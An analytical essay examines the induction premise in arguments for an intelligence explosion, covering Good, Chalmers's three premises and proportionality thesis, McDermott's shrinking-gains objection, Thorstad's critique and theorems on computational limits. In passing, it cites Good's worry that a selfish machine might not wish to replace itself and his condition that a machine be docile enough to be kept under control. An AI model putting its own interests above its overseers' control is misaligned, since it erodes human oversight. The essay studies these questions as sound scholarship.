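# The induction premise in arguments for an intelligence explosion, and whether any engineering method guarantees unbounded gains in intelligence

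## The argument for an intelligence explosion and the step it repeats

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid rise to far beyond human intelligence, in which each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one. The idea dates from the late 1950s. Arguments for it start with people building a machine that is good at designing machines, then repeat one step, in which each machine designs a better one. The conclusion follows only if that step can be repeated from just above the human level to far beyond it, and if each repetition increases intelligence enough to matter.

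### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that once somebody has designed a good enough machine, people can use it to design an even better one, and that an "explosion" will then clearly occur. Good's *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) sketches a route, starting from a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would probably cost many times as much, and one with that of the baby Newton would cost a small percentage more. People would then educate this machine, teach it the details of its own construction, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine, for which Good guessed a date of 1978.

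Later writers quote the version in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass even the cleverest human in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. *Technological Singularity*, a 1993 essay by the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, also quotes Good's forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century. None arrived, which counts against Good's estimate of when the process would start but doesn't affect the argument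 that each machine could design a better one.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argues that the definition leads to a whole sequence of increasingly intelligent machines, not a single jump. Suppose people design a machine more intelligent than any person. If more intelligence brings more skill at designing machines, this machine can design something more intelligent than the best machine people can design. Since people designed this machine, it can design something more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor.

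The induction premise leaves out how much more intelligent each machine is than its designer. If successive machines scored 100, 110, 115, 117.5 and so on, with each gain half the size of the one before, every machine would design a better one, but none would reach 120.

In 1962, Good considered that machine intelligence might have a "ceiling", leaving people with machines that were merely "fantastically useful" for information retrieval and similar work. He suggested that a brain with too many neurons, real or artificial, might be impossible to organise, just as a business or a country can be too large. But he preferred more mundane explanations of why people are not cleverer, such as that a larger head would make them top-heavy. He bet that no ceiling exists, calling it "odds on".

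### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers put the argument into numbered premises so that a sceptic would have to pick one to deny. He defines three levels. AI is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The premises are then:

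1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++.

Chalmers concludes that there will be AI++. He allows centuries for AI to arrive and decades for each later step, and he qualifies every premise with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from exercising a capacity they have to create other intelligent systems, such as war, an energy shortage, active prevention or disinclination. (Good also worried that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself with a much better one, and he proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.) The qualification turns a prediction into a claim about what machines would be able to do. Chalmers does not count everything that would prevent the explosion as a defeater. If a machine tried its best, with ample resources, and could not design a better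 one, its failure would not be due to a defeater and would be evidence that the argument is wrong.

His case for AI rests on the prospect of emulating a brain and on the fact that evolution produced human intelligence. His case for AI+ rests on what he calls extendible methods, ways of making intelligent systems that people can easily improve. He uses Good's reasoning for the move from AI+ to AI++, where the step repeats.

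### The form of the proof

Mathematical induction is a way of proving that a claim holds for every positive whole number. The first case shows that the claim holds for 1, and the step shows that if it holds for any number, it also holds for the next. For example, induction can prove that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*². For *n* = 1, the sum is 1, which is 1². For the step, if the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*², then adding the next odd number, 2*n* + 1, gives *n*² + 2*n* + 1, which is (*n* + 1)². Together, the first case and the step prove the claim for every positive whole number.

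Chalmers gives the move from AI+ to AI++ the same shape. Let AI₁ be the first AI+, and let AI₀ be its creator, human or artificial. Let δ be the difference in intelligence between them. The first case is true by definition: if there is any AI+ at all, there is an AI₁. The step concerns every later machine. Writing I for whatever measures intelligence, it reads:

For every n ≥ 1, if AIₙ exists, then, absent defeaters, it will create an AIₙ₊₁ such that I(AIₙ₊₁) ≥ I(AIₙ) + δ, where δ is a fixed positive number.

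The induction premise is that every machine in the sequence will, if nothing prevents it, produce one more intelligent than itself by at least a fixed amount. The name is descriptive; Chalmers lists the claim as premise (ii) of his supporting argument and writes that the conclusion follows "by logic and mathematical induction".

AI₁ is δ above AI₀, AI₂ is at least 2δ above AI₀, and AIₙ is at least nδ above AI₀. If superintelligence is any finite distance D above AI₀, the sequence reaches it once n is at least D/δ.

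The argument depends on δ staying fixed. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of increases, each exponentially smaller than the last, will reach a limit. Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), answered that his definitions exclude such a series, because they set a positive δ that every gain must match. His answer is logically correct, but a reader who suspects that gains will shrink can deny that AIₙ will produce an AIₙ₊₁, and Chalmers agrees that this is the premise to question. Yampolskiy's *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) reports a general form of the suspicion, that a system might improve itself infinitely many times while the total change in its intelligence stays bounded. Chalmers defends the premise with a further assumption, the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design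 intelligent systems.

### Induction from past cases

"Induction" also refers to a different kind of reasoning, the inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. Good used the word critically in this sense in 1962. He recalled that when engineers were building the first flexible electronic computers, most scientists denied that intelligent machinery was feasible. He attributed this to "primitive scientific induction", by which they concluded that no machine would do anything intelligent because none had so far. By the time he was writing, programs could play draughts and prove elementary theorems, sometimes with better proofs than their programmers would have found.

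The argument for an intelligence explosion has the form of a mathematical induction, which, if sound, holds for every case. But no theorem of arithmetic shows that a more intelligent machine can design a more intelligent successor, so the support for that step often comes from experience, and an inference from experience can fail at the next case. Chalmers, for instance, compares Alan Turing with an average human. He sees a modest difference in their ability to design things, but a large one in the results, since Turing designed a computer and the average human designed nothing important. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a critique by the philosopher David Thorstad classifies Chalmers's case as an "observational argument". Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), looks for the returns on "cognitive reinvestment" in hominid evolution, the steady growth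 of computing hardware and the history of chess programs, and he calls the subject an open problem. Such evidence can be good, but it comes from intelligence at or below the human level, and the step has to hold above that level.

Chalmers reports a parody which shows that the form of the argument can't establish its conclusion by itself. After a talk at Berkeley, a teacher in the audience remarked that the same reasoning might apply to teaching people. If a superteacher is a teacher who surpasses all existing teachers at teaching, and teaching teachers is part of teaching, then a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone will believe this conclusion. Chalmers questions the premises. It is far from clear that anyone can train a superteacher, and a teacher who is 10% better than a colleague need not produce pupils who teach 10%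 better than the colleague's pupils. He thinks a defender of the original argument can explain why machine design differs. That explanation has to rest on facts about design, because the two arguments have the same structure.

### Which method, how far, and how surely

The induction premise requires only that some method of improvement works at each level of intelligence, and the method can differ from level to level. Showing that a particular method runs out therefore does not by itself refute the premise. Balloons cannot rise above the air that holds them up, but people have gone higher by building rockets. Chalmers does not expect a single extendible method to lead from AI all the way to AI++. He expects more intelligent systems to keep finding new and better methods. Good expressed a similar view in 1965 when he wrote about the machines that ultraintelligent machines would design: "who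 am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

Allowing machines to switch methods makes the premise harder to refute, because a machine that reaches the limit of one method could still improve if it can find another. It also makes the premise harder to support. The success of today's methods is weak evidence about methods that only a future machine could find, and nobody can inspect those. A proof that a single method works at every level of intelligence would be much stronger support, so it matters whether such a method exists.

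The induction premise as Chalmers first states it covers every n, and so yields intelligence without limit, but his argument does not need that much. He notes that the premise can stop after k steps (his example is k = 100), as long as k gains of size δ are enough for superintelligence. He also offers a version in which δ is a ratio and superintelligence means a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as a hundred times. If each machine is twice as intelligent as its designer, reaching that level takes seven generations. At 10% a generation it takes 49, and at 1% it takes 463. Physical limits on computation therefore do not defeat the argument on their own unless they lie close to the human level, and Chalmers sees little reason to think that they do.

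Intelligence could increase without limit but too slowly to amount to an explosion. If successive gains were 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total would eventually pass every finite level, but it would pass 10 only at the 12,367th step and would need more than 10⁴³ steps to pass 100.

The number of steps also doesn't determine how long they take. Chalmers distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which machines design faster processors and then run on them. Either could in principle happen without the other. If speed doubles every two years of the designers' own working time, the doublings take two calendar years, then one, then six months, and infinitely many would fit into four years, though physical limits rule this out.

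A record of past gains can be a sensible basis for a forecast, but it doesn't prove the step that the argument repeats. A guarantee requires a proof, under stated assumptions, that a gain will come. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) gives a cautionary example. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, at times faster than exponentially, and a well-known model published in 1960 had it reaching infinity by 2026 if the pattern continued. The United Nations now projects that it will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. The model described the past well enough but lacked any reason for the growth to persist. Thorstad argues that believers in an intelligence explosion need to give such a reason, because their view requires rapid growth to last while intelligence rises by several orders of magnitude.

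### The trouble with measuring intelligence

Whether a gain in intelligence is fixed depends on the scale, and the choice of scale is largely a matter of convention. Suppose successive machines score 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, with the doubling continuing forever. If each score x is replaced by x/(1 + x), the same machines score 1/2, 2/3, 4/5, 8/9 and 16/17. Each still scores higher than its designer, but none will ever reach 1, so the rescaling has made an unbounded sequence bounded without changing the machines or their order. Taking logarithms has a milder effect. Scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on become a sequence that still passes every level, but its gains eventually fall below any fixed δ.

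Chalmers concedes that if the argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, there will almost certainly be a rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. He therefore admits only measures that agree well enough with intuitive judgements of intelligence. That restriction is reasonable, but the argument depends on the size of differences in intelligence, which intuition judges poorly. People may agree that one machine is cleverer than another without knowing whether the gap equals the gap between two other machines.

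The choice of measure also matters in practice, because the same progress can look explosive in transistor counts but steady in chess ratings. The best circuits held 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, an increase of about 33 million times. Yet work by Neil Thompson and colleagues, cited by the Global Priorities Institute, found that exponential improvements in hardware brought only linear gains in performance at chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction.

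The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, in a piece for the IEET (the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies), objected that one cannot even tell AI from AI+ or AI++ without a quantitative measure of intelligence, which nobody has. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) treats what it would mean for intelligence to explode as an open question and makes it a main theme. Chalmers tries to avoid the problem by dropping the word "intelligence". He says the argument needs only a capacity G that amplifies itself, meaning that systems with more of it are at least proportionately better at creating systems with more of it, and a capacity H that people care about and that rises when G rises far enough. G might be programming ability and H some kind of reasoning. Pigliucci found this no less vague, with some justice, since Chalmers does not specify either capacity. Still, the proposal does call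 for something specific. People can test programming ability, and whether other abilities rise with it is a question for experiment.

We can then ask three questions about any particular method of building or improving intelligent systems. Has the method been proved or observed to increase intelligence in some general sense, a score on one task, or the speed of a piece of software? Do the gains on that measure stay above a minimum size, or do they shrink as they accumulate? And do they stop because of a limit inside the method, a part of the system that the method never improves, or a dependence on data, computing power or human labour supplied from outside?

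## Chalmers's argument from extendible methods and its critics

Chalmers argues separately for the two steps beyond human-level AI. He bases the step from AI to AI+ on the methods people would have used to build the AI, which he expects them to be able to improve. He bases the step from AI+ to AI++ on the proportionality thesis, a claim about designers and what they can design. Familiar facts about computers, such as the steady improvement of software, are mainly relevant to the step to AI+, and there is much less evidence for the step to AI++, which is the one that repeats.

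### From AI to AI+

The argument for AI+ starts from an observation about information technology. Whenever people produce a computational product, a better one soon makes it obsolete, and Chalmers expects the same to happen to AI. He uses three premises:

1. If there is AI, an extendible method will have produced it.
2. If an extendible method produces AI, people will soon have the capacity to extend that method.
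3. Extending a method that produces AI will yield AI+.

AI+ will therefore arrive soon after AI, absent defeaters. An extendible method is one that people can easily improve to yield more intelligent systems, so premises 2 and 3 follow from the definition, and only premise 1 is open to dispute.

Some ways of making an intelligent system are not extendible. Human reproduction is the standard method at present, and improving it would not make children geniuses, though genetic engineering might change that. Brain emulation has a similar limit. An emulation copies the brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, so beyond a certain point a more accurate copy is no more intelligent.

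Chalmers thinks programming, machine learning and artificial evolution are likely to be extendible. Almost every program could be better in several respects, so a hand-written AI probably could be too. If AI came from machine learning or from artificial evolution, in which a computer varies a population of programs and keeps the fitter ones, people could improve the algorithm or run it for longer. He doubts that direct programming will produce AI, but thinks the other methods might.

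Chalmers also allows AI to come from a non-extendible method, as long as that method soon leads to an extendible one. Researchers could run emulated brains on faster hardware or in large clusters, modify them, or study them to learn how cognition works. Any of these might help researchers find an extendible method.

Another possible route to an intelligence explosion is to enhance human brains with drugs, surgery, genetic changes or implants. Enhanced people might discover further enhancements that nobody else could find, so the process could reinforce itself. But Chalmers suspects that this would be at best the first stage of an explosion as long as the enhanced system kept a biological core. Biological processing is likely to have speed limits, and the brain's architecture may limit cognition. To go further, designers would have to remove the core or build something new.

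The case for AI+ is fairly strong because a method that has already produced a machine as intelligent as an average human has to improve only enough to produce one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. An opponent could claim that humans are at or near the maximum possible intelligence, that they are at a local maximum with no easy path upwards, or that people's ability to create intelligence stops at just the human level. Chalmers finds none of these claims very plausible, since it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to an upper bound.

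The weak point in the definition is the word "easily". A method can improve for years and then stall, and the history of AI that Chalmers describes includes many such cases. Pioneers of programming, machine learning and artificial evolution all made optimistic predictions, which were followed by disappointment and reassessment. People can usually improve software, which makes premise 1 plausible but doesn't show how far any method will improve.

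### The proportionality thesis

The step from AI+ to AI++ requires every machine to exceed its creator by at least δ, the gap between the first AI+ and its creator. Chalmers derives this from the claim that a machine at least δ more intelligent than its creator can create a system at least δ more intelligent than anything its creator could have created.

Suppose AI₀ scores 100 and creates AI₁, which scores 110, so δ is 10. The best machine AI₀ can create must score at least 110, because it has already created AI₁. AI₁ can beat that by at least 10, so it can create a machine, AI₂, that scores at least 120. By the same reasoning, AI₂ can create one that scores at least 130, and so on.

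This claim is much stronger than the common-sense one that better designers design better machines. Suppose the best machine any designer can create scores 60 plus half the designer's score. Under this rule, more intelligent designers always create more intelligent machines, but the scores still follow the earlier series, which starts at 100 and never reaches 120. When the designer's score rises by 10, the score of its best machine rises by only 5. Under the proportionality thesis, the two increases keep pace, as an intelligence explosion requires.

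Chalmers lists three ways the thesis might fail. Intelligence might have an upper limit. Returns might diminish, so that a 10% increase in one generation leads to 5% in the next and 2.5% in the one after. Or intelligence might correlate poorly with the ability to design intelligent systems.

Chalmers doubts that the thesis holds for all possible systems, but his argument requires only that people can build an AI+ of some special type φ, and that systems of type φ can always create better systems of the same type. This weaker claim is easier to defend, but someone still has to find the type. Chalmers suggests only that it might be a subset of architectures.

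Setting δ by the first gap also means that a small gap gives later machines an easy minimum to meet but requires many more generations.

### G and G′

Chalmers also gives a formal version of his argument about a self-amplifying capacity G. G(x) is the amount of the capacity that a system x has, and G′(x) is the highest value of G that x can give to a system it creates. For example, if G measures programming ability, and a programmer who scores 100 could at best write a program that scores 110, then the programmer's G is 100 and their G′ is 110.

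G is self-amplifying, starting from a system x, if it meets two conditions. The first is that G′(x) is greater than G(x), so that x can create something better than itself. The second covers every system "downstream" from x, meaning every system that comes from x through a chain of creators with ever higher values of G. For any two such systems a and b, whenever G(a) is greater than G(b),

G′(a)/G′(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b).

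Chalmers's "strict tracking" condition means that if one system has 10% more of the capacity than another, the best system it can create has at least 10% more of it than the best system the other can create.

The proof takes AI₀ to be "us". People create AI₁, and δ is now the ratio G(AI₁)/G(AI₀), which is greater than 1. Strict tracking implies that G′(AI₁) is at least δ times G′(AI₀). Since people created AI₁, G′(AI₀) is at least G(AI₁). So G′(AI₁) is at least δ times G(AI₁), which means AI₁ can create a machine with at least δ times its own capacity. Repeating the argument shows that AIₙ can have at least δⁿ times the capacity of AI₀.

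Rearranging the inequality shows how much it assumes. It is equivalent to

G′(a)/G(a) ≥ G′(b)/G(b) whenever G(a) > G(b).

The ratio G′/G is the factor by which a system can improve on itself, and strict tracking requires that this factor never fall as G rises. Someone who expects diminishing returns expects it to fall towards 1. The formal version makes this disagreement precise but can't settle it, because the absence of diminishing returns is one of its assumptions.

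Taking AI₀ to be "us" also needs care, because people build advanced machines in large groups, using tools and knowledge from earlier groups. Comparing G(AI₀) with G′(AI₀) is misleading if the first is the skill of one programmer and the second is what a whole industry can build. A machine could be a better programmer than any individual and still be a worse designer of machines than the industry that built it. The proof applies only if the measure treats groups and individuals consistently.

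The second capacity, H, may lag far behind G, because the argument requires only that H reach any given value once G is high enough. Chalmers gives an example in which a hundredfold increase in H takes a thousandfold increase in G. If G grows by 10% a generation, this takes 73 generations, instead of the 49 it would take if H kept pace with G. He considers it an open question how well different capacities correlate. Design ability might not correlate with happiness, for instance, but it might correlate with the ability to create happy systems.

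### McDermott's shrinking gains

According to Chalmers's 2012 reply, McDermott concluded from his point about shrinking gains that "the argument is unsound". Suppose intelligence starts at 1 and the first machine is 10% more intelligent than its creator. The table compares three rules for what happens next.

| Gain in each generation | After 1 | After 2 | After 10 | After 49 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
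| Always 10% | 1.10 | 1.21 | 2.59 | 106.7 | Passes every level |
| 10%, then half the previous percentage each time | 1.10 | 1.155 | 1.213 | 1.214 | Never passes about 1.214 |
| 10% divided by the number of the generation | 1.10 | 1.155 | 1.330 | 1.553 | Passes every level, but takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ generations to reach 100 |

If each generation improves on the last by 10%, machines pass 100 times the starting level in the 49th generation. If the gain starts at 10% and halves each generation, every machine is better than the last, but the total gain never exceeds about 21%. If the gain is 10% divided by the generation number (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on), the total grows without limit, but slowly. Doubling the starting level takes 622 generations, and reaching 100 times the starting level would take about two trillion years at one generation per second.

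Chalmers answered that his definitions require a fixed minimum gain, δ, at each step. Under the halving rule, the first machine scores 1.1, so δ is 0.1. The next scores 1.155, a gain of only 0.055, so it doesn't qualify as an AI₂. If it is the best machine that AI₁ can create, the sequence ends at AI₁.

The stipulation makes the inference valid, but the definition of AI₂ gives no reason to think that an AI₂ will exist. If gains halve, the premise that every AIₙ will create an AIₙ₊₁ is false and the argument is unsound, as McDermott said. Chalmers is right that the arithmetic gives no reason to expect gains to shrink, but it also gives no reason to expect them not to, so the argument depends on evidence for the premise.

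Gains of 1/n in the nth generation also break the stipulation, even though intelligence then grows without limit. A fixed minimum gain is therefore sufficient but not necessary for unbounded growth. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical paper from the research organisation Forethought, gives the general condition that the sum of all the gains must be infinite. A fixed minimum also caps the number of generations needed to reach any given level.

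Chalmers supports the claim that AI++ will come "soon after" AI+ by adding the premise that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than the brain.

Even very small gains could take intelligence past every level in a finite time if the generations became shorter quickly enough. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* proves that, when improvement comes in discrete steps, this happens only if the gains sum to infinity and the generation times have a finite sum. In a speed explosion, generation times halve at each step and so have a finite sum. Gains of 1/n would then be enough, because they sum to infinity. But according to the paper, it is highly unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. If each generation must take at least some minimum time, no rate of improvement can produce infinite growth in a finite time.

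### Whether better designers keep finding better methods

McDermott also objected that the key premise relies on extendible methods, and that no method extends without limit. Chalmers answers that he uses extendible methods only to get from AI to AI+, where a small extension is enough. Beyond AI+, his argument relies on machines finding new methods.

This account of his 2010 argument is accurate and answers McDermott's objection as reported. But if extendible methods play no part in the step from AI+ to AI++, their record can't support that step. The expectation that more intelligent systems will keep finding better methods is close to the proportionality thesis, so it can't be independent evidence for that thesis.

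Chalmers does offer some independent considerations. He imagines possible systems as points in a landscape, with more intelligent systems higher up. A designer who makes only small improvements is "hill-climbing", and may get stuck on a local peak, where every small change makes the system worse. He thinks this is less likely in a space with an enormous number of dimensions, because there are so many paths upwards. Designers can also use "hill-leaping", which means spotting a promising region some distance away and building a system there directly. Neither method may be able to reach some regions, but he thinks the two together could take designers far beyond ordinary human capacities. In his 2012 reply, he adds that the space of possible computations is vast, and that it would be extremely surprising if evolution had come close to exhausting it.

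These are good reasons to doubt that progress stops at the human level, but weaker reasons to think that gains keep their size. A landscape can have paths that rise forever while becoming less steep, as happens when each gain is inversely proportional to the generation number. Hill-leaping also requires designers to recognise a good distant design before building it, and the proportionality thesis is partly a claim about how much this ability improves as designers become more intelligent.

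Chalmers has a fallback if returns do diminish. He imagines a being that could achieve in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. Even without better algorithms, such a being would be many levels beyond humans, and he suggests that the gap would be at least as large as the one between a human and a dog. This may well be true, and it would matter a great deal. However, he stipulates in his 2010 paper that an increase in speed alone is not an increase in intelligence. Extreme speed would, as he says, have effects close to those of an intelligence explosion, but it would not show that intelligence itself keeps rising.

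### Thorstad on Turing

Chalmers responds to the objection about diminishing returns by suggesting that a 10% increase in intelligence-related capacities would lead to breakthroughs, and so to a gain of well over 10% in the next generation. His only direct evidence is a comparison between Turing and an average human.

Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from one moment in the history of computing, whereas the proportionality thesis has to hold over many generations. All three rules in the table start with the same 10% gain, so observing that gain doesn't show which rule is correct. The two rules with shrinking gains also give the same result for the second generation and differ only from the third onwards, yet intelligence levels off near 1.2 under one and grows without limit under the other.

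The timing of Turing's work is a further problem. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first and later catches take longer. Turing worked at the start of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries, so one would expect him to succeed even if returns fell sharply later.

Thorstad also argues that the example confuses intelligence with the ability to design intelligent systems. He says many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much less capable of designing such systems. Chalmers could restate the example in terms of design ability alone, since his formal version allows any suitable capacity. But then he would have to show that the computers Turing designed were good designers, and it isn't obvious that they had any design ability. It also isn't clear that the difference in design ability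 between Turing and an average person was small.

This criticism defeats the example. Strict tracking compares two designers with the best designers that each could create, all on one scale. The Turing case provides no such figures and shows only the undisputed point that a talented person can invent something of enormous importance.

Thorstad also gives reasons to expect gains to shrink. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and he argues that this would still happen if machines did the research, because the difficulty lies in the problems themselves. Bottlenecks are another reason. If designers can't reduce a tenth of an algorithm's running time, the algorithm can never run more than ten times faster, even if the rest takes no time.

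These reasons cast doubt on the premise but don't refute it, and Thorstad doesn't claim that an intelligence explosion is physically impossible. He also targets a somewhat stronger claim than Chalmers needs. Thorstad describes the singularity hypothesis as requiring sustained exponential or hyperbolic growth, whereas Chalmers's version with a fixed difference δ allows the percentage gain to fall. If intelligence starts at 1 and each generation adds 0.1, the first gain is 10% and the gain on reaching 100 is only about 0.1%, but intelligence still reaches 100 after 990 generations. A falling growth rate is therefore an objection to this version only if the absolute gains also shrink or the generations take too long.

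The gains in chess and Go that Thorstad cites are linear when measured in Elo ratings, but this too depends on the scale. Elo ratings are logarithms of a more basic measure of playing strength, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out. On that measure, the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. Linear growth in ratings is then exponential growth in strength, and it is not obvious which should count as growth in intelligence. This weakens the example from games, but it does not affect his points about bottlenecks and ideas becoming harder to find.

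Chalmers suggests that the teaching explosion in the superteacher parody might fail because the brain's limited capacity leads to diminishing returns. A teacher can improve what pupils know and how they think, but has to work with the brains they already have. A designer of machines could in principle change the hardware, the architecture and the learning algorithm. This difference is a better reason for optimism about the thesis than the example of Turing, but it applies only to methods that change all three. If a method leaves one of them unchanged, that part may limit the machines just as the brain limits the pupils.

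### Recent replies to the philosophical critics

Some defenders have responded to this kind of philosophical criticism by arguing for a weaker conclusion. In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Tom Davidson of Forethought and a co-author define the singularity hypothesis as the claim that rapid technological progress will follow once AI systems can contribute to AI research, and they distinguish weak and strong versions of it. They argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety as the strong one, but has considerably stronger arguments behind it and faces less compelling objections. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly treats the most extreme scenarios as highly improbable, but argues it is credible that recursive self-improvement could change the capabilities of AI models enough, and quickly enough, to matter for safety.

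Retreating to a weaker version is reasonable, because a process can be important without being unbounded. If the first gain were 100% and each later percentage gain were half the one before, intelligence would level off at about 4.8 times its starting value. Most of that increase would come in the first few generations, and it could have serious consequences if they were short. A defender of the weaker version can rely on evidence from a limited period and need not show that returns last indefinitely. But the weaker version is not Chalmers's conclusion that there will be AI++, which requires gains large and numerous enough to cover a gap as large as the one between a mouse and the most intelligent human.

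Davidson and his co-author also defend strong growth more directly, with empirical evidence about progress in machine learning and a mathematical model of the conditions under which strong growth would occur. This is better support than the Turing comparison because it concerns the methods people use to build AI, and anyone can check whether the conditions hold.

Chalmers would probably welcome the change of focus. In 2010 he thought the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion was that people or machines might choose not to create more intelligent successors. Two years later, after reading 26 commentaries on his paper, he was mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on the proportionality thesis. He wrote that he had no conclusive argument that AI++ was possible, and that he was inclined to think the success of his arguments might depend largely on that thesis and on the structure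 of the space of possible intelligences.

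## Theorems on whether a machine can always be surpassed

A theorem about the space of possible intelligences would support Chalmers's argument better than any number of examples like Turing. Several theorems are relevant to the argument, some decades older than his paper. Each uses a mathematically definable stand-in for intelligence, such as the time a program needs or the sequences it can predict. How much a theorem implies about intelligent machines depends on how much of intelligence its definition captures.

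### Hard problems

McDermott (2012) claims, in an informally stated theorem, that there are no extendible methods in Chalmers's sense unless P = NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some program can solve in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem, such as the square or the cube. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Suppose a driver wants to know whether some route visits a hundred towns in under 1,000 kilometres. Checking a proposed route is quick, but every known method of finding one can take time that grows faster than any fixed power of the number of towns. This problem is NP-complete, so if a program could solve it in polynomial time, programs could solve every other problem in NP in polynomial time too, and P would equal NP. Most computer scientists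 believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it.

In McDermott's version of an extendible method, each step of improvement must produce a program that solves, in polynomial time, all the solvable cases of an NP-complete problem up to a certain size, and that size grows with the number of steps. Given a problem of size n, one could run the method until it produced a program good enough for that size, and then run that program. If each step of improvement is also quick, the whole procedure takes polynomial time, which implies P = NP.

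Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, two researchers who defend the possibility of an intelligence explosion, replied that it doesn't require anything like this. A program only has to improve itself until it vastly outperforms people, and people can't solve large NP-complete problems efficiently either. They think P probably differs from NP, but they deny that this counts against an explosion. Muehlhauser reports that McDermott agreed with the reply.

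The reply seems right. The theorem concerns exact solutions in the worst case, and according to Wikipedia's *NP complete*, programmers often handle NP-complete problems with rules of thumb and approximations. Even a stronger theorem about extendible methods would mainly affect the step from AI to AI+, where Chalmers needs only a small extension.

Hard problems do give some reason to expect diminishing returns. If the time a problem takes doubles whenever its size grows by one unit, a machine a million times faster can handle problems only about 20 units larger in the same time. If intelligence is measured by the largest such problem a machine can solve in a given time, enormous increases in speed produce only small gains in intelligence.

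Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, collects several limits of this kind. A more intelligent player cannot improve on a program that plays draughts perfectly, and no amount of intelligence will solve a problem that has no solution method. He adds that if P differs from NP, some problems will only ever have approximate solutions, and any improvement in those will come from hardware and not from higher intelligence. This last inference looks wrong, because a more intelligent programmer can find a better approximation method that runs on the same hardware.

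Yampolskiy also cites work by Hans Bremermann, Jacob Bekenstein, Seth Lloyd and others on the physical limits that the speed of light, quantum noise and gravity set on computation. He argues that more complex systems need more matter, so the supply of matter in the universe limits intelligence. He grants that people are "obviously far away" from that limit, so it need not prevent the finite number of steps that Chalmers's argument needs.

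### Classes of computing power

The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord bases his objection on what machines can compute with unlimited time and memory. He places ordinary computers in M2, the class of Turing machines. Another class, M3, contains hypothetical machines that could do what no Turing machine can, such as decide for every program whether it will ever stop. No machine in M2 can create a machine in M3 by computation alone, because any machine it could specify and run as a program would itself be a Turing machine. Bringsjord concludes that a sequence starting from ordinary AI can never reach AI++.

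The conclusion follows only if AI++ must belong to M3. Chalmers answers that mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein all fit within M2, if people are in M2, and that Bringsjord gives no reason to think any human is near the top of it. The classes do not depend on speed, memory or skill. A home computer from the 1980s and a modern data centre fall into the same class if each is given unlimited memory and time, though the data centre is far more capable in practice.

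Chalmers also thinks M2 machines might be able to build an M3 machine. The theory of computation covers machines that use only their own resources and digital inputs and outputs. If nature contains processes that no Turing machine can compute, an AI that controls physical equipment might use them to build an M3 machine.

Bringsjord also argues that humans are already in M3 while AI is confined to M2, so AI will never reach the human level. Chalmers sees little reason to believe that humans are in M3. If they are, and if they are natural systems, then natural processes put them there, and an artificial system could presumably exploit the same processes.

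Jiří Wiedermann's version uses finer levels. He places cognitive systems in an infinite hierarchy of increasingly hard mathematical questions, with human-level intelligence no higher than the second level, and Yampolskiy infers that an AI that matches humans is unlikely to reach a higher one. Chalmers's first answer applies here too. AI++ has to exceed people by as much as people exceed mice, and a classification that puts mice and people at the same level can't measure that difference.

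### A designer that knows its successor

Alexander (2019), in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, comes much closer to contradicting the induction premise. He proves that, under certain assumptions, a machine always ranks above any machine it designs.

Alexander's ranks are ordinals, which extend the counting numbers beyond the finite. The ordinal ω is the first one larger than all of 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. It is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and eventually ω·2, ω² and far larger ones. Alexander represents ordinals by computer programs. A program that prints nothing stands for 0. If a program prints only programs that stand for ordinals, it stands for the smallest ordinal larger than all of those. So a program that prints the program for 0 stands for 1, and one that prints the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on forever stands for ω.

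Writing a program for ω + 1 or ω + 2 is routine, but at certain points, such as ω, the programmer has to notice a pattern and find a way to get past it. Alexander conjectures that each such leap takes more intelligence than the one before. He therefore defines a machine's intelligence as the smallest ordinal larger than every ordinal for which the machine knows a program.

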